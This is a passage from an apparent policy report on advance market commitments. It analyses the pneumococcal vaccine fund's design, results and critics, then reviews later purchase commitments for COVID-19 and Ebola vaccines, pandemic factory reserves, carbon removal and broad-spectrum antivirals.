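GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) and Pfizer signed provisional contracts in March 2010. The contracts became final when the committee approved GSK's vaccine in April and Pfizer's in August. Using a committee separate from the donors gives a supplier some assurance that the donors can't escape their promise by reading the specification more strictly after the supplier has built its factory. The World Bank held the donors' money in trust for a similar reason.

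The cap on the tail price protected the countries. A health ministry that adds a vaccine to its routine program can't easily drop it later, so it needs to know the price won't jump when the donors' money runs out.

The donors promised to buy only part of what a supplier pledged. Gavi's *1st supply agreements* lists standard purchase commitments of 20, 15 and 10 percent of the yearly pledge in the first three years. A company pledging 30 million doses a year was therefore guaranteed sales of 13.5 million doses out of a total pledge of 300 million. It could collect its full subsidy only if enough countries ordered the vaccine. Countries also had to reach 70 percent of their children with the standard vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which ruled out those with the weakest vaccination programs.

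In 2013, Pfizer agreed to lower its tail price from $3.50 to $3.30 by 2014, both for doses it had already promised and for new ones. In return, Gavi guaranteed payment of the tail price on 80 percent of the doses contracted for 2013 to 2015.

### What did a supplier earn?

The donors wanted 200 million doses a year, and a supplier's share of the fund matched its share of that target. GSK's first contract was for 30 million doses a year, which is 15 percent of the target. It therefore earned 15 percent of the $1.5 billion fund, or $225 million.

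At $3.50 a dose, GSK's $225 million subsidy covers about 64 million doses, roughly the first fifth of the 300 million it had promised over ten years. GSK got $7.00 for each of those doses, the $3.50 price plus the $3.50 subsidy, and would get $3.50 or less for every later dose. If it sold 30 million doses a year from the start, the subsidy would last a little over two years.

Over the whole contract, GSK could earn $1.05 billion from the ordinary price and $225 million from the subsidy, an average of $4.25 a dose. The donors paid most of the subsidy early rather than offering a flat $4.25, which let GSK recover the cost of its factory sooner and reduced its loss if countries later ordered less than planned.

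The $1.5 billion was only a small part of the vaccine's expected cost. Buying 200 million doses a year for ten years at $3.50 each would cost another $7 billion, nearly all of it from Gavi's other funds because the countries paid so little.

### Why tie the subsidy to capacity?

A simpler commitment would pay a fixed subsidy on every dose until the fund was empty. In their theoretical paper on the hold-up problem, Kremer and colleagues show that this subsidy would not persuade a lone supplier to build a bigger factory.

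Suppose a $300 million fund pays a company $3 a dose. A factory that makes 20 million doses a year empties the fund in five years, and one that makes 50 million empties it in two. The company collects $300 million either way. It doesn't gain by collecting early, because in the model the money left in the fund earns interest for the program at the same rate the company could get elsewhere.

Under the pneumococcal rule, by contrast, a company that pledges 50 million doses a year gets two and a half times as much money as one that pledges 20 million, so it has a reason to build more production capacity.

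The model expresses this in a few symbols. Let P(Q) be what the donor would pay for one more dose when the factory makes Q doses a year. Let c be the cost of producing a dose, κ the yearly cost of the capacity to make it, and β the company's share of the gains when it bargains with the donor. If the donor owned the factory, it would expand until

P(Q) = c + κ

A separate company pays for the capacity itself but keeps only the share β of the gains, so it stops sooner, at

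P(Q) = c + κ/β

A fixed fund of size F adds βF to the company's profit at any level of capacity, so it leaves this second equation unchanged. With a supply pledge, the equation becomes

P(Q) = c + κ/β − rF/q

where r is the interest rate and q is the target supply. The last term is the extra reward for each dose of capacity, and it makes the company build more.

Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Let c and κ each be $1, the company's bargaining share be 0.4, and P(Q) be $5 − Q/50, with Q in millions of doses. For each design, the table gives the outcome when the donor chooses the best terms for itself. The cost column shows the yearly interest on the fund.

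| Design | Capacity, in doses a year | Yearly cost of the fund |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 75 million | Nothing |
| Fixed subsidy until the fund is empty | 75 million | Wasted, whatever its size |
| Subsidy tied to a supply pledge | 107 million | $69 million |
| Payment only if the company makes a stated quantity | 150 million | $56 million |

With a smaller fund, a donor gets the most vaccine by contracting for a stated quantity. Under a supply pledge, the donor pays the same rate for all the company's capacity, including what it would have built anyway. Under a contract for exactly 150 million doses, the donor only has to pay enough to leave the company as well off as it would have been without a commitment.

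To write such a contract, however, the donor has to know the company's costs. The economists advising on the pneumococcal fund interviewed people in the industry and hired consultants, but they still couldn't narrow the plausible range for the cost of a dose by much. The company makes a large profit if the donor guesses too high, and refuses the contract if the donor guesses too low. Paying for the factory instead of the doses has another weakness, because the company could put up a shabby building, collect the money and abandon it.

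In the model, several competing companies usually build more capacity than a single company would, but the fixed subsidy still adds none, while the supply pledge still adds some. The advisers recommended the supply pledge, and the donors adopted it.

### How a distant product changes the design

When the pneumococcal commitment opened, vaccines covering the strains common in poor countries were already in late-stage trials. Most of the research was done, so the main task was to get companies to build enough manufacturing capacity. In 2004, a malaria vaccine was much further from completion, and a commitment for a product at that stage also has to reward the research.

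The fixed fund can do that job well even though it adds no capacity. A company decides whether to start a research project based on the total reward, so it doesn't matter if the fund pays the same for a small factory as for a large one. In the example above, the company would earn $22.5 million a year without any commitment, so it wouldn't start if inventing the vaccine cost the equivalent of $50 million a year. A fixed fund worth about $69 million a year would be just enough to change that, since the company would keep 40 percent of it. The company would still build capacity for only 75 million doses, so a donor that wanted more would also need a supply pledge or a stated quantity.

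The specification is also harder to write for a distant product, and a company might meet it with something useless. The donor could refuse to pay, but Kremer and colleagues explain why a company might not expect it to refuse. The money in the fund can't be spent on anything else, so once the useless product exists, the donor and the company both do better by completing the sale and splitting the money. A company that foresees this can skip the research needed to make a useful product.

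If a country must make a small payment of its own for each dose, called a copayment, its threat to refuse a useless product is believable, because it would be spending its own money for no benefit. A copayment therefore matters much more for a product that is still far from completion than for one that buyers can already examine. Copayments also protect donors if the need disappears. If scientists wiped out the mosquitoes that carry malaria, countries would not order even an excellent malaria vaccine, and the donors would keep their money. The company would bear that loss, so it would want a larger reward at the start.

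Uncertainty about costs can make a product that is still years away cheaper to buy. A company about to open a factory knows its production costs better than the donor does, so the donor has to pay extra. Ten years earlier, neither side knows the costs, and the donor avoids that extra payment. Kremer and colleagues find that this saving can exceed the added cost of paying for research. The company may still know more than the donor about whether the science will work, though.

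Donors also have to decide whether to reserve money for later suppliers. The pneumococcal donors wanted several suppliers, to lower the price and protect against supply interruptions. Kremer and Glennerster had preferred to concentrate the reward on a single supplier and rely on a price cap, with penalties for failing to deliver. The argument for their approach is strong when a product is still far from market, because reserving money for the second and third companies weakens the incentive to be first.

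Sayed and Snyder find that if funders have to set money aside in advance, dividing one fund equally among all the successful companies requires the smallest sum. Promising each of five companies $100 million, by contrast, would tie up $500 million, even if only one or two were likely to succeed.

### What the fund bought

| Year signed | Supplier | Doses pledged per year | Tail price at signing | Money from the fund |
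|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | GSK and Pfizer | 30 million each | $3.50 | $450 million |
| 2011 | GSK and Pfizer | 18 million each | $3.50 | $270 million |
| 2013 | GSK and Pfizer | 24 million and 26 million | $3.40 | $375 million |
| 2018 | Pfizer | 19 million | $2.95 | $142.5 million |
| 2020 | Serum Institute of India | 10 million | $2.00 | $75 million |

The suppliers pledged a total of 175 million doses a year, close to the target of 200 million. GSK lowered its price to $3.05 starting in 2017, and Pfizer's price fell to $2.90 in 2019. Gavi (2020) announced that the Serum Institute's price was 43 percent below the starting price.

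By 2016 the vaccine had reached 60 of the 73 countries. Kremer and colleagues say that annual distribution had passed 160 million doses by then, enough for over 50 million children. Gavi's contract tables show 134 million doses for 2016 and 176 million for 2017, so distribution may have passed 160 million slightly later. By 2018 nearly half the children in the 73 countries were receiving the full course, a higher rate than in the rest of the world. India, by far the largest of the countries, had started only in 2017, and in just five states.

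Kremer and colleagues report that by early 2020 the program had immunized more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. In June 2020, Gavi claimed 225 million children had been immunized. The different dates probably explain most of the gap, because Kremer and colleagues' detailed figures stop in 2018, at 143 million, when the program was reaching tens of millions of children a year.

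Saving 700,000 lives is a large achievement, but pneumococcus had been killing about that many people every year, and the donors had hoped to prevent 7 million deaths by 2030. The vaccine was still very good value. At the initial prices, it cost about $83 to save one year of healthy life, in countries where income per person averaged $1,638. The World Health Organization counts a treatment as highly cost-effective if a healthy year costs less than average income.

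### Would the vaccine have arrived anyway?

These results show that the vaccine was worth buying, but not that the advance market commitment was worth making, since Gavi might have bought the same vaccine in the ordinary way. To estimate the commitment's effect, Kremer and colleagues used rotavirus vaccine, which protects children against severe diarrhea, as a comparison. Gavi was paying for it in the same countries at about the same time, but without a commitment.

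For each vaccine, they divided coverage in the 73 countries by coverage worldwide in each year after its introduction. A ratio of one means that poor countries have caught up. The pneumococcal vaccine reached a ratio of one almost five years faster than the rotavirus vaccine did, and its shortages were less severe.

The economists then estimated how many fewer children would have been immunized if pneumococcal vaccine had spread at the rotavirus pace. For each year, they multiplied the gap between the two ratios by worldwide pneumococcal coverage and by the number of infants in the 73 countries. The yearly results add up to about 67 million children. At three doses per child and 0.063 healthy years saved per dose, over 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

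The estimate's main weakness is that it rests on a single comparison between two vaccines that differed in more than their funding. Pneumococcus was the leading cause of severe pneumonia, so health ministries may have wanted that vaccine more. According to Gavi's final evaluation, demand could plausibly have been high without the commitment. A production problem at a rotavirus manufacturer would also widen the gap between the two vaccines, and this method would wrongly count the difference as an effect of the pneumococcal fund.

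Slow progress in richer countries can also make the commitment look more effective than it was. The method predicts coverage in the 73 countries from worldwide pneumococcal vaccine coverage, so the prediction falls if high prices hold back middle-income countries. Countries outside the program did face much higher prices.

Even a perfect comparison with rotavirus couldn't separate the effect of the commitment's design from the effect of the extra $1.5 billion. The donors might have achieved as much by giving Gavi the same sum to spend as it liked.

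Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't reliably tell what would have happened without the commitment. They argue that the vaccine does so much good that even a small chance of speeding it up would still justify the fund.

Their own figures allow a rough check. The fund had allocated $1.24 billion to GSK and Pfizer, and each extra dose cost the donors about $4.30 on top of the subsidy, including delivery. If the commitment caused the whole difference from rotavirus, it saved healthy years at about $170 each. If it caused a tenth of the difference, the figure is about $1,050. Both are below the $1,638 threshold, so the economists' argument holds by that standard. But donors can often find health programs that save a healthy year for a few hundred dollars or less. If the alternative costs $500, the commitment had to cause roughly a quarter of the difference to be the better choice.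 (This leaves out the benefits after 2018, which would improve the result.)

Gavi's evaluation used three other vaccines for comparison instead of one, and included interviews with 71 experts. It concluded that the commitment had probably led to higher coverage than other vaccines achieved, and so saved more lives. Some effect on coverage is therefore fairly likely, but Gavi was evaluating its own program, and the comparison vaccines differed from this one in ways that affect demand.

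### The critics' case

Opponents of the idea before the fund existed included the Oxford economist Andrew Farlow and Donald Light, whose 2005 criticism of the likely cost is cited by Kremer and colleagues. After the program had run for a decade, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) could base its criticism on results. Its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) accepts that the fund increased supply in developing countries but finds fault with almost everything else.

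MSF's most basic objection is that the donors chose the wrong disease. A pneumococcal vaccine had been on the market since 2000, and poor countries went without it because it was too expensive. Other companies were already developing their own vaccines before the fund existed. The commitment could therefore do little to speed up research, although that was the first of its four official goals.

The evidence supports MSF on this point. The first vaccine did not cover all the strains common in poor countries, so the later ones were an improvement, but they were already in late-stage trials when the donors made their pledge. Gavi's evaluation found no evidence that the commitment had sped up the development of any new product. It did find that suppliers had developed vials holding several doses, which were cheaper and helped them expand supply.

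MSF also objects that Pfizer and GSK received 82 percent of the fund, at a price the donors had set without knowing what the vaccine cost to make. The two companies had lowered the price by only about 15 percent in ten years, and the vaccine remained among the most expensive Gavi supported. Countries that become too rich for Gavi's help may struggle to afford even the tail price. MSF wanted future commitments to require suppliers to disclose their costs and share their technology with manufacturers in developing countries.

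From 2012 to 2014, supply also fell short by up to 29 million doses. According to MSF, this delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries, and an estimated 26 million children were born without access to it. MSF blames forecasts that were too low and companies that built only enough capacity to fill their contracts. Gavi's evaluation, by contrast, calls the forecasts structurally optimistic. Both could be right if the first forecasts were too low and later ones too high.

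The model predicts the companies' caution. The fund paid only for pledged capacity, so a supplier had little reason to build more than the buyer had ordered. UNICEF had also deliberately ordered less than the forecast amount in each of the first four rounds, partly to leave room for new suppliers. The money it held back might have bought more vaccine earlier, when no new supplier was ready.

The new supplier, the Serum Institute, took ten years to arrive. It won its contract in June 2020 and got 5 percent of the fund. Its executive director, quoted by MSF, had predicted years earlier that most of the money would go to big drug companies, with "maybe a few crumbs left for us." Two days after the Serum Institute signed, donors withdrew all the remaining money and moved it to a new fund for COVID-19 vaccines (Usher, 2020, *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western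 firm wins tender*). Going by Gavi's figures, that was about $190 million. Donors had urgent reasons to move money in the middle of 2020, but a company deciding whether to enter the next such market late will probably remember the withdrawal.

Gavi's evaluation also found that the commitment did little to create price competition. It attributes this to the design of the subsidy and the Serum Institute's late entry; the designers had expected a new product much sooner. Kremer and colleagues suggest that the reserved money may have helped persuade the company to enter, but the company also received substantial push funding, and nobody knows which mattered more.

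### Was $3.50 too much?

Kremer and colleagues reply that the price should not be judged against manufacturing cost. The donors needed to offer enough for a company to take part, and that could be well above the cost of making a dose. The company had to pay for a factory, and it might fear that a low price for poor countries would lead richer countries to demand the same price. Lower-income countries in the Americas were paying $12 or more a dose, while the US government was paying $137.

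The economists also argue that donors should err on the high side, because an offer that is $1.50 too low might mean no vaccine at all, while overpaying by that much wastes only the $1.50. They calculated how likely a refusal of $2.00 would have to be before $3.50 became the better offer. That threshold depends on what else the donors could do with the money.

| Cost of saving a healthy year in some other way | Risk of refusal above which $3.50 is better |
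|---|---|
| $1,638 | 1.5 percent |
| $500 | 5.4 percent |
| $150 | 25.4 percent |

If the donors' other options were only as good as the one in the first row, they were right to offer $3.50, because nobody in 2009 could have been 98.5 percent sure that the companies would accept $2.00. If the donors could have saved a healthy year for $150 elsewhere, offering $2.00 would have been a reasonable gamble. The calculation compares only these two prices, so it doesn't show whether $3.00 would have been safe enough.

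There is some evidence that a lower price would have been enough. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one of the two companies would probably have accepted less than $3.50, because both kept supplying the vaccine after prices fell. This is weak evidence on its own, because a company that has already built its factory will accept almost any price above the cost of production. Pfizer's 2018 contract is better evidence, because Pfizer pledged another 19 million doses a year at $2.95, although it also received the $3.50 subsidy on its first doses.

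The Serum Institute's $2.00 price is weaker evidence of what the donors could have paid in 2009, because it came ten years later from a company that had push funding and a vaccine that was somewhat cheaper to make. The donors probably overpaid, but by much less than the gap between $3.50 and $2.00 suggests. The cost information MSF demanded would have helped them judge the price. In the model, though, a donor that doesn't know a company's costs has to leave some profit to an efficient supplier or accept less vaccine from an inefficient one. Critics can always call that profit a giveaway once the costs become known.

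### Why the donors chose a vaccine that nearly existed

Kremer and Glennerster designed the commitment to draw companies into research that nobody was doing. The first one instead paid companies to make more of a vaccine they had almost finished developing, and it seems to have done that reasonably well. The choice was partly political, because a company with a nearly finished vaccine has a much stronger reason to lobby for a fund that will buy it than a laboratory with an early idea does. Politicians also prefer programs that produce results before they leave office.

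Kremer and colleagues also see a problem with donors choosing a disease before settling the terms. Once the money is earmarked, the designers care more about getting a product than about getting it cheaply. Kremer and colleagues suggest having several groups design commitments for different products and compete for the funding. They also suggest launching several commitments together, some for products close to market that can show results quickly and others for products further away.

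Nobody has yet launched such a bundle. CGD, which advocates the method, counts only a handful of advance market commitments since 2009, including one for carbon removal. It says there are so few because they require large sums, each one takes time to design, and there is a shortage of institutions able to run them.

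## Have purchase commitments worked for products or threats that were still far off?

The pneumococcal fund bought vaccines already in late-stage trials, for a disease that was killing children every day. A government that wants a defense against a new threat may have to promise money before the threat appears, before a working product exists, or both.

### COVID-19 vaccines

Operation Warp Speed, which the US government launched in May 2020, backed six COVID-19 vaccines and gave most of their makers three kinds of support at once. It paid for development, including trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. It paid companies to manufacture doses during those trials, so the government would lose the money if a vaccine failed. It also ordered hundreds of millions of doses in advance. Moderna got about $955 million for development and an order worth about $1.5 billion for 100 million doses,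 while Pfizer took only an order.

A company normally waits for trial results before it pays for large-scale production, because it would lose that money if the vaccine failed. Once the government took on that risk, production and trials could overlap. The program backed six vaccines, so it could withstand the failure or delay of some of them. The FDA authorized Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines in December 2020, Johnson & Johnson's in February 2021, and Novavax's in July 2022. The other two, one from AstraZeneca and one from Sanofi and GSK, never received US authorization.

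The European Union used similar contracts. By November 2021, the European Commission had signed €71 billion worth, for up to 4.6 billion doses, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Special report on EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement*. That is about €15 a dose. In most of these contracts, the Commission shared the development risk and helped companies prepare for large-scale production. But the EU started buying later than the United Kingdom and the United States. The Court found that when deliveries fell far short in early 2021, most of the EU's contracts had no specific terms for dealing with the disruption.

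Poor countries waited longer for vaccines. COVAX, an international program that Gavi helped to run, pooled donors' money to buy doses for them. It had hoped to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, but didn't deliver its billionth until January 2022. COVAX had to raise money before it could place firm orders, and by then richer countries had reserved much of the early supply. It also relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, which was making AstraZeneca's vaccine. India restricted exports in March 2021, when its own epidemic was surging, and the Serum Institute did not resume shipments to COVAX until November. COVAX couldn't easily replace those doses, because most other manufacturers had other buyers to supply first.

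The response to COVID-19 is good evidence that a government can get a new vaccine quickly by sharing costs with several companies and ordering early. But we can't infer much from it about threats that haven't appeared, because in 2020 every company could see the demand. Pfizer would have had eager customers even if the US government had ordered nothing. The vaccines also built on years of publicly funded research, including work on mRNA, the technology used in projects that HHS cancelled in 2025.

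Pfizer's COVID-19 pill better shows how companies behave when a threat is only a possibility. *Advance Market Commitment for Broad-Spectrum Antivirals* (2024), by the Market Shaping Accelerator, a University of Chicago group that designs pull funding, recounts that Pfizer found a promising antiviral during the SARS outbreak of 2002 but shelved it when the outbreak ended. Pfizer resumed work on it after COVID-19 appeared, and the resulting drug, Paxlovid, arrived almost two years into the pandemic.

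### Gavi's agreement with Merck on Ebola

By January 2016, the Ebola epidemic in West Africa had killed more than 11,300 people and was ending. Interest in a vaccine could easily have faded, as it had for Pfizer's SARS drug. Gavi had pledged in 2014 to spend $300 million on Ebola vaccines (Medical Xpress, *Global Vaccine promises $5 million to develop Ebola vaccine*, 2016), but no company yet had a licensed one to sell.

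Gavi paid Merck $5 million toward the development of the Ebola vaccine later sold as Ervebo. Gavi's *Agreement will help push vaccine towards regulatory approval* (2016) says that Merck had to apply for a license by the end of 2017 and keep 300,000 doses available from May 2016 for trials and emergencies in return. If regulators approved the vaccine, Gavi could start buying it for a stockpile. Scientific American's *Unusual Deal Ensures Ebola Vaccine Supply* reports that Gavi had never before committed to buying an unlicensed vaccine. The $5 million works out at about $17 for each dose Merck had to keep ready.

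Those doses proved useful in 2018, when Ebola broke out in the North Kivu and Ituri provinces of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). Health workers vaccinated more than 300,000 people there and in neighboring countries. They could start before the vaccine was licensed because the agreement had kept doses available for emergency use. Gavi (2021) credits the vaccine with helping to end the outbreak in June 2020. European and US regulators had approved the vaccine in late 2019, almost two years after Merck's agreed deadline for applying.

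It is hard to know how much Gavi's promise contributed to this. Canadian government scientists had first engineered the vaccine. Work on Ebola vaccines had begun more than a decade before the epidemic, mainly because of fears of bioterrorism, and a trial in Guinea had already produced encouraging results when Merck signed. Merck had also promised poor countries the lowest possible not-for-profit price, so it can't have signed in the hope of a large profit from Gavi's purchases. The agreement is better evidence for paying a company to keep an unlicensed product available than for relying on a future market to motivate one.

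Gavi later funded a stockpile of 500,000 licensed doses. Between January 2021 and July 2026, the stockpile's managers allocated just over 56,000 doses to Ebola outbreaks in the DRC, and preventive campaigns for health and other frontline workers used another 167,000, according to allAfrica's *WHO and Africa CDC Welcome the Allocation of Ebola Vaccines*.

In May 2026 the DRC declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, another species of Ebola. By November 17 it had recorded 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to the WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Regulators have licensed Ervebo only against the Zaire species. Laboratory and animal studies suggest it may offer some protection against Bundibugyo, but nobody knows whether it does in people. In August the stockpile's managers released 70,000 doses, 20,000 of them for a large trial and the rest for health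 and other frontline workers. The DRC's government had requested another 500,000, according to Xinhua's *DR Congo to use Ervebo vaccine in Ebola outbreak after 70,000-dose allocation* (2026).

The first vaccine designed for Bundibugyo went into testing on November 30, more than six months after the outbreak was declared. AP's *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026) reports that the University of Oxford and the Serum Institute developed it, and that Moderna was preparing to test another. Gavi's 2016 agreement named one species because Merck's vaccine was for that species. A broader promise could have rewarded a Bundibugyo vaccine too, but a donor would have had trouble justifying the expense because the virus had caused only two known outbreaks before 2026, both small.

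In 2026 the European Union's health agency HaDEA sought bids for a pilot reserve of several unlicensed vaccines against filoviruses, the family that includes the Ebola and Marburg viruses (HaDEA's *Clinical trial preparedness for filovirus outbreaks* (2026)). The reserve has a budget of €16 million over four years, according to a European Commission notice. It would let researchers start a trial soon after an outbreak begins, though they would still have to find out whether the vaccines work.

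### Paying factories to be ready

Nobody knows which strain of influenza will cause the next pandemic, so a government can't order the right vaccine in advance, but it can reserve a manufacturer's output. Britain signed such agreements with GSK and Baxter in 2007. When the H1N1 pandemic began in 2009, Britain turned them into orders, and vaccination started in October, about six months after scientists identified the virus. But the pandemic was milder than planners had feared, fewer people wanted the vaccine, and the government had to negotiate with GSK to cancel part of its order.

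Influenza is an easy case for this method, because manufacturers change the strains in their seasonal vaccines every year. For an unfamiliar virus, someone must first design a vaccine for the reserved factory to make.

The European Union has reserved factories for three types of vaccine, partly to avoid relying on one design. Under contracts signed in June 2023, Pfizer and several European manufacturers keep enough capacity ready to make 325 million doses a year. In normal times, they must keep their facilities up to date, train staff and monitor their supply chains, according to HaDEA's *Framework contract signed under EU4Health to guarantee a fast response* (2023). In an emergency, the European Commission decides whether to buy vaccines, and the factories start production. The companies still own the plants, but the Commission has a priority right to what they make (European Commission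 presentation, 2022).

The program, called EU FAB, has a budget of €160 million a year, or about 49 cents for each dose of yearly capacity. If a vaccine takes two doses and a pandemic comes once in 40 years, the EU will have paid about €39 by then for the capacity to make one course a year. By the lowest estimate in the first section, an extra course of yearly capacity during COVID-19 was worth $576, so EU FAB could be worth its cost even if only about a tenth of its capacity were extra.

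It is unclear how much extra vaccine the EU's payments would produce, because Pfizer would probably use its factories to make pandemic vaccine anyway. To the extent that it would, the EU is paying to get vaccine earlier, which benefits Europeans but may make other countries wait longer.

The reserved factories also haven't been tested in a real emergency. The European Commission's *Review of the implementation of the operations* of its health emergency authority, which covers events up to November 2024, notes that the EU had never activated its emergency rules for supplying countermeasures. Emergent's plant in Baltimore showed that paying to reserve a factory does not guarantee that it works. Pfizer has a much stronger record of making vaccines at scale, which reduces that risk, and regular practice runs could reduce it further.

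### Carbon removal, a product with almost no customers

Taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it permanently helps limit climate change for everyone, so no single customer has much reason to pay for it. In 2022 a group of companies led by the payments firm Stripe launched Frontier, which promised to buy about $1 billion of carbon removal by 2030. Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) announced more money from buyers including Google and the AI company Anthropic, bringing the total to $1.8 billion.

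Frontier calls itself an advance market commitment, but it selects its suppliers and has examined more than 500 companies. In this report's terms, it is a publicly announced budget for advance purchase contracts. Most of the money goes to contracts that pay for carbon removal on delivery, and a smaller part goes to early-stage companies as advance payment.

By October 2026, Frontier had signed contracts worth $679 million for 1,835,427 tons. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, or 5 percent, according to Frontier's *Progress* (2026). The other 95 percent is still pending, because many of the contracts run for years and suppliers have to build plants first. About 70 percent of all deliveries had come since November 2025. If suppliers delivered 50,000 tons in 2026, as Frontier expected, and then doubled their output every year, they would have delivered about 1.6 million tons by the end of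 2030. If output stayed at 50,000 tons a year, they would need another 35 years to deliver the rest. Frontier warns that some deliveries may never happen.

Prices haven't fallen yet either. Frontier's contracts up to November 2025 averaged about $363 a ton, and those signed since then about $415. The increase doesn't prove that costs are rising, because the average depends on which methods Frontier buys in a given year. Frontier thinks the main methods could eventually cost between $60 and $300 a ton.

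Frontier seems to have drawn in new suppliers, which the pneumococcal fund largely failed to do. It says the number of carbon removal companies has grown from about a dozen in 2022 to hundreds now. In one group of young companies it bought from, 67 percent of founders said that Frontier's launch had played a role in their decision to start a company (Frontier (2024)). These founders had just received Frontier's money, so they had reason to give it credit, and interest in climate technology was growing anyway. Still, a company founded after the purchase commitment is better evidence that the commitment had an effect than a vaccine that was already in late-stage trials.

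Frontier's promise has not created a lasting market. More than 350 other companies have bought carbon removal since 2022, but ESG News' *Frontier Secures $915 Million from Google, Anthropic and Tech Buyers* notes that the industry still relies heavily on a few buyers. Frontier estimates that removing a billion tons or more a year would cost hundreds of billions of dollars annually, far more than voluntary buyers can spend. It now requires each new deal to have a credible route to long-term demand, mostly from government rules or purchases. Makers of medical countermeasures face a similar problem when the first stockpile order ends, although the US government has usually kept buying.

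### Drugs for viruses that nobody has seen

A broad-spectrum antiviral works against many related viruses, so a drug developed now might treat a virus that scientists haven't yet discovered. But companies have little reason to develop such drugs, because a pandemic may not come until after the patent expires, and a drug that stops an outbreak in its first weeks sells far fewer doses than one that arrives when millions of people are ill.

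In February 2026 BARDA opened a $100 million prize competition for antivirals against two virus families, one including dengue, Zika and West Nile and the other including chikungunya. ASPR (2026) announced in August that the total had risen to $150 million and that nine teams had won $2.5 million each. The next stage offers up to $52.5 million, which leaves $75 million for any later stages.

BARDA gave the first awards for written plans, and the teams will spend them on laboratory work, so at this stage the prize resembles a research grant. Later awards depend on results. ASPR's *BARDA Launches $100 Million Prize Competition to Spur Innovation* (2026) describes the expected stages:

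1. Teams submit concept papers.
2. They identify promising compounds and show that these reliably act against the viruses.
3. They improve the compounds, show that they work in living animals and choose the best candidate.
4. They complete the safety studies that the FDA requires before human trials.

The competition ends there, before the expensive trials, and ASPR doesn't mention any promise to buy a successful drug. Dengue alone infects millions of people a year, so there might be some ordinary demand, but many of those patients live in poor countries. Without a buyer, a winner could go bankrupt, as Achaogen did after BARDA had paid to develop its antibiotic.

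In 2024, the Market Shaping Accelerator and SPRIND, a German government agency that funds breakthrough inventions, proposed a commitment that would cover the later steps. Governments would promise $3.5 billion for antivirals that companies could adapt quickly to new viruses. They would use the money to reward research, pay for some factory capacity, and buy 20 million doses for stockpiles over 20 years and another 60 million after an outbreak. A country that contributed a tenth of the money would get a tenth of the doses.

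Nobody can run a trial against an unknown virus, so SPRIND's *Transforming Pandemic Preparedness with Platform-Based Broad-Spectrum Antivirals* (2024) suggests testing drugs against known ones. For example, a drug that worked in animals against SARS, MERS and COVID-19 would probably work against other viruses in the same branch of the coronavirus family. A company could also seek approval for a disease that is already circulating, such as influenza, which would give it some ordinary sales.

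The two organizations favor pull funding because several very different technologies might work and no funder knows which to choose. GAO, which consulted experts on antivirals, describes a more conventional approach that uses research grants for early work and purchase commitments for completed drugs.

### Where does the 1,000-to-1 return come from?

The Market Shaping Accelerator estimates that the commitment would bring $3.7 trillion in expected benefits, after discounting. That is about 1,000 times the $3.5 billion cost.

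SPRIND's *Antiviral Pandemic Preparedness Could Avoid $28 Trillion in Global Losses* (2024) gives the assumptions behind a related estimate. It models a repeat of COVID-19 in which a drug becomes available 100 days after the first infection and halves both transmission and the risk of death. In the model, the drug keeps infections and deaths below 1 percent of COVID-19's totals.

| Loss avoided | Value |
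|---|---|
| Deaths | $7.8 trillion |
| Lost economic output | $11.8 trillion |
| Lost schooling | $8.6 trillion |
| Total | $28.2 trillion |

The result depends on getting the drug to people before they infect others. Suppose each patient would otherwise infect R others, and a fraction f of patients take the drug in time. On average, each patient then infects

R × (1 − 0.5f)

other people, and the outbreak shrinks only if that number is below one. If R is 1.5, more than two-thirds of patients have to take the drug in time. If R is above 2, the drug can't stop the outbreak alone, even if every patient takes it. SPRIND based its model on the infections recorded during COVID-19, when restrictions and caution were already holding R down. Tecovirimat's disappointing trials are a reminder of how late many patients start treatment.

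In SPRIND's announcement, Rachel Glennerster, one of the Accelerator's directors, put the expected benefits at "hundreds of billions of dollars", which would be roughly 30 to 260 times the cost. The gap between her figure and the $3.7 trillion shows how much such estimates depend on their assumptions. But even if the $3.7 trillion is a hundred times too high, the benefits would still be more than ten times the cost, so the case for spending the money doesn't depend on the exact ratio. The ratio can't show whether $3.5 billion is enough to persuade companies to try, or whether any would succeed.

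No funder has tested the idea. According to CGD, the Accelerator never tried to raise the $3.5 billion for the antiviral commitment because it thought the sum was too large. Its portfolio has two global health projects that are raising money: a test for infections in newborns, which needs $60 million, and sensors for safe water, which need about $12 million. Spread over 20 years, the antiviral commitment would cost $175 million a year, about a fifth of BioShield's 2026 budget.

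### Distant threats and distant products

Purchase commitments have worked better for distant threats than for distant products. Most of BioShield's early suppliers provided products for attacks that might never come, but VaxGen's immature vaccine failed. The successful vaccines for Ebola and COVID-19 relied on years of earlier research that governments had largely paid for. No funder has yet made a large purchase commitment for a drug that hasn't been invented against an unknown virus.

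The table runs roughly from the nearest case to the furthest.

| Commitment | The threat at signing | The product at signing | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumococcal fund, 2009 | Killing children every day | In late-stage trials | Reached more than 150 million children |
| Operation Warp Speed, 2020 | Already a pandemic | Entering or approaching human trials | Three of six vaccines authorized by February 2021 |
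| Gavi and Merck on Ebola, 2016 | Epidemic ending, likely to return | Promising results from a large trial | More than 300,000 people vaccinated by 2020; protection against the 2026 species unknown |
| British influenza agreements, 2007 | Expected, but strain and date unknown | Established vaccine that needed a new strain | Vaccine ready in about six months; more than people wanted |
| EU FAB, 2023 | Unknown disease and date | Factories ready, vaccine perhaps not yet designed | No emergency use reported up to November 2024 |
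| BioShield's early contracts, 2004–2007 | Attacks that might never come | From finished to many years away | Six of seven companies supplied products; the largest contract failed |
| Frontier, 2022 | Climate change under way, but almost no buyers | Mostly experimental | 5 percent of contracted tons delivered |
| BARDA's antiviral prize, 2026 | Known virus families, possibly new members | Written plans | Nine teams funded; no promise to buy |
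| Market Shaping Accelerator's antiviral plan, 2024 | Unknown virus | Not yet invented | No funder |

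## Which AI-enabled defenses could be bought in advance?

The medical record suggests four tests for a defense that a funder might promise to buy.

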